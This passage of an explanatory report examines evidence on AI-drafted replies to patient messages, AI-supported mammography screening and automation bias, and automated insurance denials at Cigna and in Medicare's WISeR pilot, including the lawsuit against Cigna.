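| Started with a blank page | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Started with the draft, kept less than 10% | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| Started with the draft, kept at least 10% | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

Clinicians who made real use of a draft spent 14 fewer seconds writing but 19 more seconds reading. They took 153 seconds in total, which was not significantly different from the 157 seconds for replies started from a blank page. More often, clinicians opened a draft but kept hardly any of it, by the study's 10% cut-off, and these replies took longest of all. That cut-off is crude, however. By another of the study's measures, these drafts still shared 58% of their words with the replies.

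The blank-page replies are also an imperfect baseline, because clinicians who chose a blank page had the draft on the screen too, and some of them probably read it first. The study therefore compares two ways of working with the tool and cannot show how long replies took before the hospital had it.

Patients got longer replies for about the same clinician time. Replies based on a draft had a median of 54 words, compared with 34 for those written from scratch. The extra words may explain something useful, which would be a benefit that the timings don't measure, or they may be padding that gives patients more to read as well.

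### Drafts for messages that need no answer

In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) studied 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024. They used 19.4% of the AI drafts overall, and better instructions to the model raised the share from 12% to 20% during the study. Replies that began from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for replies written from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The saving is about 7%, but staff chose which drafts to use and may have picked the easier messages.

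The system drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of the messages were never answered. A patient who writes only to say thank you may not need a reply, but the doctor still finds a draft under the message.

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, each with an AI draft, and staff answer 200 of them. If they use the draft for 19.4% of these answers, they use about 39 drafts and save 24 seconds each time, or about 16 minutes in total. Glancing at each of the 961 unused drafts for one second would cancel out that saving, and at five seconds each the glances would take 80 minutes. Drafting a reply to every message gives staff five times as many drafts to check as they need. The glance times are invented, but NYU Tandon also reports that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out the saving.

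AI can also reduce the number of messages doctors handle. In 2023, Kaiser Permanente used it to label incoming messages. Over five months, regional staff resolved 1.5 million of nearly 5 million messages. Some of that work moved from doctors to other people, but nobody had to read an extra draft for each message.

### How much of a draft a doctor keeps

Clinicians rarely send a draft unedited. In one pilot reviewed by Hu and colleagues, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much editing drafts need. They collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural hospital system linked to Dartmouth College, used 144,000 to train models, and tested drafts on sets of 100 to 300 messages.

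In this study, a language model compared each AI draft, sentence by sentence, with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message, to find how much of each also appeared in the other. No clinician edited a draft, and nobody measured time.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the commercial models tested, these shares were 43% and 20%. To turn the draft into their own reply, clinicians would have had to add more than half of the reply and delete four-fifths of the draft. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two shares into a single score and conclude that such drafts would reduce editing by about 26%. The score weights deletions and additions equally, although deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one.

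They then tried using one clinician's reply as the draft for another, which reduced editing by only 24%. The AI's drafts were therefore about as useful as a colleague's, and most of the remaining editing comes from differences between clinicians. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* supports this explanation. Primary care doctors in that study rated replies written by AI and by staff, and doctors who rated the same reply hardly agreed on whether it would be usable as a draft (0.01, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

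Newer models may therefore save less editing than one would expect from their medical knowledge, unless they also learn how each doctor likes to answer. But the 26% figure may be too pessimistic, since a doctor might happily send a sound reply that differs from the one they would have written.

Some of the differences are substantive. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and included a treatment plan in 19%. The smaller models, when researchers had not adapted them to the task, asked about symptoms in only 2% of drafts and included a treatment plan in 82%. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, a review of AI replies in primary care, similarly found that 37% of 139 replies to general questions had shortcomings in gathering information.

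Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft included advice about adjusting her diet to the drug. The physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant. Someone who only corrected what the draft said could easily have missed that question.

In the same article, the computer scientist Sarah Preum warns that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor". The article also suggests that editing may take longer than writing, which is plausible for poor drafts, but the study did not test it. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when doctors need to edit less than 30% of the content. The drafts in the study needed much more editing than that.

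### Where drafting has saved time

*An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (Proctor, Lawton and Sinha, 2025) describes one of the larger deployments. The study followed 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 specialties from August 2023 to July 2024. They used 38% of the drafts, and using a draft shortened response time by an average of 13 seconds.

Support staff saved 23 seconds per message, while clinicians saved only 3. A clinician who used a draft for 20 messages a day would save one minute. The difference is probably because messages about appointments resemble each other and need little medical judgment, which makes a draft quick to check. Reluctance to try the tool does not explain the difference, since clinicians used drafts more often than scheduling staff did.

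Later reviews have not found large savings either. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025 and reported low use, editing of nearly every draft and inconsistent time savings. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, November 2026), another review, still cites the Stanford pilot and the study by Proctor and colleagues for live use. Live pilots mostly used GPT-4, so their results are weak evidence of how much time today's models would save.

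AI has done better at writing up visits. Wang and Wang describe a randomised trial of software that listens to the consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors using it spent about 22 minutes less on notes for every eight hours with patients. One reason may be that a doctor who has just seen the patient can check the notes from memory, whereas checking a reply to a message may mean opening the patient's record. Doctors still need to check the notes. In a separate pilot, 5.3% of 356 AI-drafted notes contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected.

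### Errors that doctors let through

Doctors would save more time if they edited the AI's drafts less, but some drafts are dangerous. Hu and colleagues describe a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of the drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death.

In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the experiment. Twenty primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and could edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians.

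Afterwards, 75% of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 90% found them trustworthy. Only one physician had dealt with every faulty draft, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had let an error through.

The two-thirds figure is only a rough estimate because it comes from 20 physicians and four faulty drafts. The share of faulty drafts was also high, at 22%. If faulty drafts are rarer in practice, the experiments on rare targets suggest that doctors would miss an even larger share of them. On the other hand, the simulation involved no real patients. Physicians may check more carefully when an error could harm someone, and knowing the patient could help them notice it.

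### Why doctors feel relieved without saving time

AI drafts probably bring some relief because many people find it easier to correct a text than to start one, even if both take equally long. Clinicians seem to notice this difference between effort and time. In a pilot described by Hu and colleagues, 72% of survey respondents thought AI drafts could reduce their mental load, but only 41% thought the drafts could reduce their time in the inbox.

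Drafts can also make the work more pleasant. One San Diego physician liked their empathetic tone because "it makes me feel better sending it". *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a small study of a tool that summarises patients' records. Users called the tool "super helpful" but reported that preparing a chart took about as long as before. One explained that "proofing" the AI's text was a new step.

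The most striking evidence of relief comes from Stanford, but it is weaker than it looks. Clinicians' average mental load fell from 61 to 47 on a scale from 0 to 100, and exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. But the average clinician used only about nine drafts in the five weeks. Doctors and other senior clinicians in the digestive and liver department used an average of 1.1 drafts each, probably too few to explain the 16-point fall in mental load among those who answered the surveys.

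The survey respondents may have used more drafts than their colleagues, and reading a draft may help even a clinician who then writes a different reply. But the pilot had no control group, and only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys. Some of the improvement may have come from a quieter month, or from clinicians being pleased that the hospital was doing something about the inbox.

Stanford's clinicians also continued to believe that the tool saved time, although the computer logs showed no saving. Before the pilot, they tended to agree that it would save time, with an average answer of 2.23 on a scale where 1 is the strongest agreement. Afterwards the average was almost the same, at 2.29. However, the logs count only from the last time the clinician opened the message. If a doctor reads a message in the morning and answers it after lunch, the logs miss any time the tool saved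 or added during the morning's reading.

More worryingly, some doctors may feel relieved because they check less. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, 80% of the physicians agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload, and as a group they missed most of the errors. Wang and Wang point out that when staff make few edits, the drafts may be good or the review may be superficial. A hospital that tracks only satisfaction and the amount of editing cannot tell which is true.

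## AI in breast-cancer screening

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer have saved far more work with AI than doctors who answer patients' messages have. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and found more cancers. But in laboratory experiments, radiologists often follow an AI's wrong suggestions and miss cancers they would have spotted without the AI.

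### Two readers for every image

Sweden invites about a million women to screening each year, and two radiologists examine each woman's images, according to Imaging Technology News. European guidelines recommend this practice, called double reading, because a single radiologist misses more cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, radiologists do about 2,300 second readings for each extra cancer they find.

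Screening radiologists look at hundreds of images a week, most of them normal, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme. If screening finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year sees about 25 cancers. People are bad at watching for signals this rare. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* points out that experienced breast radiologists are also scarce, which makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries. The workload will probably grow, because guidelines now also recommend screening for women in their forties and early seventies.

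### How the Swedish trial divided the work

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden to either AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading without AI. The same 16 radiologists read the images for both groups. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

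In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Its makers had developed it on more than 200,000 examinations, including earlier images of cancers that radiologists had overlooked. They set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The second reader could see the first reader's verdict, as in the region's ordinary screening.

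The system also marked suspicious areas, but only on examinations that scored 8 or more, because too many marks might distract the radiologists or cause false alarms. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they read each image first without the marks and then with them. They had instructions to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores for further tests, unless the alarm was obviously false. In all other cases the decision was theirs, and two radiologists could settle a difficult case in a consensus meeting.

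The saving comes from sorting the examinations. Out of every 100, 90 need one reading and 10 need two, which makes 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%.

The actual figures were very close to this. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists did 46,345 readings for 39,996 women in the AI group and 83,231 readings for 40,024 women in the other group. The AI group averaged 1.16 readings per woman against 2.08 in the other group, or 44.3% fewer. Both averages are a little higher than in the simple calculation, partly because the researchers also counted readings at consensus meetings.

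### Readings and minutes

Lång and colleagues counted readings, not minutes. If AI makes each reading slower, the saving in time is smaller than 44%.

Studies disagree about whether AI shortens the time radiologists spend reading screening examinations. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, timed radiologists in Sweden with a stopwatch. Double reading took an average of 21 seconds per examination without AI and 13 seconds with it, a drop of 38%. They also cite an earlier study in which reading time rose from 63 to 72 seconds with AI, and can only speculate about why the results differ. In their own study, they stopped timing when the reader decided whether to flag the examination, so their figures exclude the time spent describing findings. The radiologists also read every examination without AI first and again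 with AI six weeks later, so familiarity may explain some of the time saved.

Inspecting the AI's marks seems to take time. In an experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases where the AI had marked nothing and 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

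Most of the Swedish saving would remain even with the less favourable timings. If every reading took 14% longer with AI, as in the study where readings took 63 seconds without AI and 72 seconds with it, total reading time would still fall by 36%. Each reading would have to take about 80% longer to cancel the saving. Alternatively, if reading speed did not change, a programme could screen about 80% more women with the same workload for its radiologists as before.

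A risk score takes a moment to read, and in nine cases out of ten it removes the need for one reading of the mammogram. AI drafting brought no comparable saving, because clinicians had to read the drafts as well as the messages. Screening AI also doesn't increase the number of mammograms, which depends on how many women the programme invites.

### What the final results prove

The saving would not be worthwhile if single reading missed more cancers. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. Some were invisible on the previous mammogram, but in earlier studies 20–30% had already looked highly suspicious on it.

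*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table also includes the detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same women.

| Measure | Meaning | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | Per 1,000 women screened | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
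| Sensitivity | Share of all cancers (screening plus interval) found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer who got the all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defined success as an interval-cancer rate no more than 20% higher with AI. Given the rate in the double-reading group, that limit allows about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women. How much extra risk is acceptable in return for the saved work is a value judgment.

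The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI passed because 1.18 is below the agreed limit of 1.20. AI-supported screening is therefore unlikely to be worse by more than that limit, but the result does not establish that it is better. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That is 82 interval cancers instead of 93. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The reported drop in aggressive types, from 59 to 43, is based on the same small numbers.

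The gain in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but it is harder to interpret. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other group, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer cancers turned up afterwards in the AI group. Because participants were assigned at random, both groups probably had about the same number of cancers to begin with, so many of the remaining 65 may have undetected counterparts in the other group.

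Finding the extra cancers early could save lives if they are dangerous. Some may never have caused harm, and finding those would be overdiagnosis, which still raises the measured sensitivity. Among the first 80,000 women, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were "in situ", meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

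The trial also cannot separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the recall rule, because it tested them together. It had no group in which one radiologist worked without AI. All the readings took place at one centre, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Fifteen of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging, and only those 15 could read examinations alone. The trial therefore did not test what would happen if a programme gave single readings to beginners.

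### When the AI is wrong

Beginners are also misled most by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

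| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right after a wrong suggestion. The figures do not show how the same radiologists would have done without suggestions, and the correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column. A wrong rating also does not necessarily lead to a wrong decision about whether to recall the woman. Still, a drop this large is hard to explain unless many radiologists were following the suggestions.

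Chen's team used a real commercial tool and did measure unaided performance. Ten readers judged 60 cases without AI, then judged them again with AI at least six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly more briefly. False alarms did not mislead them in the same way. On the 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The harm came mainly from cancers the AI failed to mark, as with the errors of omission in the flight simulator.

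In a Swedish study, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues timed radiologists reading old screening examinations with and without AI. Half of the 758 examinations were from women with cancer. The radiologists were faster with AI, but their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, a relative drop of 7%. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. Their specificity rose from 67% to 86%.

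The loss looks different when compared with ordinary screening, where other radiologists had read the same examinations with a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study's readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became quicker to flag it. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and it moved the readers part of the way back toward ordinary screening performance.

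They therefore distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the first, the AI changes how readily a radiologist flags a mammogram, so missed cancers and false alarms move in opposite directions. This can be useful if the AI's threshold is well chosen, and it probably explains much of the 7% drop. In the second, the radiologist copies the AI's mistakes. This is always harmful, and the experiments by Dratsch and Chen show more of it.

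### Why the trial could still succeed

The experiments and the trial are compatible, mainly because the AI gives misleading reassurance far less often in screening than in the laboratory. In the main part of the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, which puts the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy at about 62%. If only 1% had been wrong, and each wrong suggestion had been as likely to mislead, their accuracy would have been 79%.

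*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian screening data, tested the version of Transpara that the Swedish trial used. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 45% of those that later surfaced as interval cancers.

Applying these shares to the rates in the double-reading group gives about 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women that would score below 10. Roughly one of those is an interval cancer, which two radiologists without AI miss anyway. Double reading would find the remaining 0.65 or so per 1,000 women, but a lone radiologist might overlook them because of the low score.

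In Chen's experiment, readers missed 45% of the cancers they had found unaided when the AI did not flag them. If the low scores misled radiologists as badly, they would miss about 0.3 more cancers per 1,000 women. Even if they missed all 0.65, the loss would be less than half of the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 that the AI group gained overall. This estimate is rough because it combines Norwegian and Swedish figures with a small experiment, but it shows how AI can improve the overall result despite severe automation bias, because it helps radiologists find many more cancers than it leads them to miss.

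Sorting also changes how common cancer is in each pile. If 1,000 examinations contain five cancers that radiologists would find, the 100 with the highest scores contain about 4.4 of them, or one in every 23 examinations. Among the other 900, the rate is about one in 1,400. Two readers therefore check the examinations where cancer is common enough for people to stay alert, and one reader checks the rest, where there is almost no cancer to find.

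Radiologists may be less alert when reading that second pile. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect them to become less suspicious when they know an examination has a low score. Cancers in that pile are even rarer than the items that players of the search game mostly missed. The published rates do not show how many of these cancers the lone readers caught, although the interval cancers limit how large the overall losses can have been.

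Radiologists in the trial had to look at the image before they saw any marks. This order may have helped by giving them a chance to form their own view. But the score was visible from the start, and the researchers did not compare this order with any other, so no one can say how much protection it gave.

Radiologists who had spent years reading without AI did most of the work, and their habits may change as they use it. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy in which doctors' unaided detection of adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began to use AI routinely. It was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall. A screening programme could check for the same effect by occasionally having its radiologists read without AI.

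### Images that no radiologist reads

If one reader is enough for nine examinations in ten, some of those examinations may not need a reader at all. Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing radiologists, because at least one still has to read each examination. That requirement was part of the trial's design, and it doesn't show whether the single readings of low-scoring images found enough cancers to be worth the time.

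The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Both met the study's standard for non-inferiority. This suggests that adding a radiologist to AI finds about 6% more cancers than using AI alone, though the estimate is uncertain and the true figure could be close to zero.

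The United Kingdom is now testing the more cautious option, replacing the second reader with AI, in a trial called EDITH. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, describes a study with 700,000 women at 30 sites. Every woman would still have one human reader, so the saving in readings should be close to the Swedish one. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

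In Córdoba, Spain, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues let AI clear the low-risk examinations without any human reading. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the study included 31,301 women and that two-thirds of the examinations never reached a radiologist. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and the detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, according to France's Institut national du cancer.

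However, recalls rose by 14.8% and failed the study's non-inferiority test. Each additional recall means more tests for the hospital and an anxious wait for the woman, so some of the saved work returns later. The increase came from ordinary digital mammography. With tomosynthesis, which images the breast in layers, recalls and detection stayed stable while the workload fell by 65.5%.

Dropping the human reading also removes one way of discovering the AI's mistakes. When a radiologist finds a cancer in an examination the AI scored as low risk, the programme learns of the error at once. Without that reading, it finds out only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening, unless radiologists read a random sample of the images the AI has cleared.

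## Doctors' sign-off on automated insurance denials

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica reported these figures in 2023, based on internal company records that it reviewed with The Capitol Forum. Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure.

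### Why a doctor has to sign

American insurers review care at two points. In claim review, the insurer decides whether to pay for treatment the patient has already had. In prior authorisation, the doctor needs the insurer's approval before treating the patient. The insurer can refuse at either point because it considers the care not "medically necessary". A wrong refusal in claim review leaves somebody with an unpaid bill, while one in prior authorisation can delay or prevent treatment.

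Whether care is necessary depends on the patient, and billing codes describe a patient only roughly. Many states therefore require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica they expect the insurer's doctors, known as medical directors, to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use their expertise.

Former executives estimated that processing a denial costs up to a few hundred dollars, because a nurse screens the claim before a medical director reviews it. Cigna found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests without reviewing the claims.

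### How PxDx works

Cigna recruited Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, around 2010 to find savings. His team listed tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that justify each one. The company called the system PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis".

When Cigna receives a bill, software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code. If the two match on a list of covered combinations, Cigna pays automatically. Cigna says it covers vitamin D tests, for example, for more than 200 diagnosis codes. If the codes don't match, the software flags the claim and sends it to a medical director, who can sign the denial. The patient's doctor can then appeal or resubmit the bill with a different code.

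Medical directors receive these claims in batches. Cigna says that a batch never exceeds 50 claims and that the doctor reviews each one individually, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. But a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

People disagree about whether to call PxDx AI. The benefits consultancy NFP calls it AI in *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). In a press release, Cigna (2023) described it as software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

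PxDx applies fixed rules that people wrote, and neither side's account suggests that it learns from data, so calling it "AI" is a stretch by today's usage. "Algorithm" seems fair, since the word covers any step-by-step procedure a computer follows. The label makes little difference to the medical directors, who still have to decide whether to accept a machine's output and have far too much of it to examine closely.

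### A hundred hours of doctors' time

Signing off on 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, which is two months of full-time work for more than 70 doctors. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Spending five minutes on each would have taken that doctor about 10,000 hours, and those two months had only 1,416 hours in total.

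Muney told ProPublica that reviewing every rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. But Cigna could probably have afforded a short review, judging by its own figures. In 2014, when it considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list, it estimated that this would produce 17,800 extra denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A full review costing a few hundred dollars would have exceeded that saving, but five minutes of a doctor's time, at an assumed $200 an hour, would have cost about $17.

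Five minutes might not have helped much, however, because the doctors apparently did not have patients' medical records. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document in which both sides summarise their positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but does not give another. It says medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". The list does not include the patient's medical record, and former employees told ProPublica that the doctors never saw one. A doctor who sees only the codes can confirm that they don't match, which the software has already established, but cannot find out whether the patient needed the test.

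Cigna also argues that the process does little harm because it applies to about 50 cheap tests and procedures, and only after treatment, so it never stops anyone from getting care. Patients who used a doctor in Cigna's network should not receive a bill. Cigna says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx and that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, but Muney was certain that PxDx had improved Cigna's own profits.

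If the 94% also held in early 2022, the software handled about 5 million claims in two months and paid 4.7 million of them without a doctor. That benefited the people who got their money quickly, but the figures don't measure how carefully anyone examined the other 300,000 claims.

### What the court decided

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) lists six plaintiffs, led by Suzanne Kisting-Leung. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge mostly assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law.

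The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed on 31 March, let part of the case continue. Judge Dale Drozd dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because none had identified a term in their insurance plan that covered the treatment. Kisting-Leung and two other plaintiffs also lost their claims about PxDx, because Cigna had produced evidence that it never used PxDx on their bills and they had offered none to the contrary.

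For the other three, the judge allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to follow the terms of their plans. The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors operated PxDx. The judge held that the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

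Two of the three could also pursue a claim under California's unfair competition law. That claim rests on a state rule that only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny care as medically unnecessary. The judge reasoned that if doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the plaintiffs alleged, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

Cigna also argued that federal law on employee benefits overrides the California rule. The judge disagreed, because the rule regulates insurance, which federal law leaves to the states. The judge reasoned in part that under it, Californians can no longer accept automated denials in return for a lower premium.

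The case has a trial date of 30 November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August. The stipulation names only two plaintiffs and proposes a deadline of 29 October 2026 for them to ask to represent everyone affected. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, but the court has not yet ruled on whether the 1.2-second figure is correct. A similar class action, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut.

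### Medicare's experiment with prior authorisation

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people who are over 65 or disabled, is testing a newer kind of automated review. Traditional Medicare has seldom required prior authorisation, but in January 2026 it began requiring it for 13 services in six states, including steroid injections for back pain, under a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). One of the pilot's targets is skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds. Medicare's spending on them had risen nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*.

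Under WISeR, doctors' offices upload medical records to a private contractor, whose AI can approve a request at once. Jeremy Friese, head of the contractor for Oklahoma, says its system immediately approves 88% of the requests that the clinical data support. A human clinician must review every denial, Hanson writes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Similarly, PxDx software can approve claims without a doctor, but a doctor must sign each denial. WISeR's clinicians, however, can read the patient's records, and they decide before treatment.

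In April 2026, *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, reported that the University of Washington's hospitals waited 15 to 20 days for decisions. Before the pilot, decisions took one day for urgent requests and three days for standard ones. Almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal steroid injections.

It is unclear what the hospitals' earlier figures measured. They are identical to the deadlines that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, sets for WISeR itself, and traditional Medicare had mostly not required approval for these services before. Whatever the earlier figures measured, a wait of 15 to 20 days exceeds those deadlines.

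Abe Sutton, who leads the CMS centre that runs the pilot, told KFF Health News that the pilot "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care". He also said that CMS was resolving a backlog of payments in Arizona and welcomed feedback from doctors. He did not address the Washington figures in these replies.

None of these accounts shows that the clinicians who review denials caused the delays. CMS launched the pilot about seven months after announcing it, and contractors were still adding features in the spring. In Washington, only the employee who had submitted a request could follow its progress, so it could stall when that person was away. Muoio (2026), in *Delays, tech failures abound in CMS' WISeR AI prior auth pilot*, describes technical failures and miscommunication. In the first months, CMS wrote to four of the six contractors about problems such as backlogs,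 missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials.

These letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, by the foundation's Cohen (2026), covers about 1,000 pages of records released earlier. It describes widespread delays and denials, and some reports of harm to patients. Democrats in Congress had already asked CMS for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

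Some denials also raise doubts about the quality of the human review. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, documented four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the denial cited numbness as the reason. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and received a denial that discussed the middle of the back. The doctors suspect AI errors, while Friese has not heard of any hallucinations. If a clinician reviewed these denials, as the rules require, the reviewer either made the errors or failed to catch them.

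Contractors have a financial reason to let denials through, because they earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but that matters only when patients appeal. If a clinician spends longer on a file and then approves the request, the contractor pays for the extra time and misses out on a share of the savings.

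The pilot seems to reduce use of the services it targets. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*. In the first six months, steroid injections in the spine fell by about 15% relative to other states and the other targeted services by about 20%, while untargeted services did not change significantly. Levin-Scherz considers the targeted services low-value care, though some patients may benefit from them. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (2026), the health policy researcher Miranda Yaver argues that WISeR creates administrative barriers and delays critical care instead of reducing waste. The drop in use fits both views, because the number of procedures does not show whether patients did not need an injection or gave up waiting for one.

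### What state laws require of the reviewer

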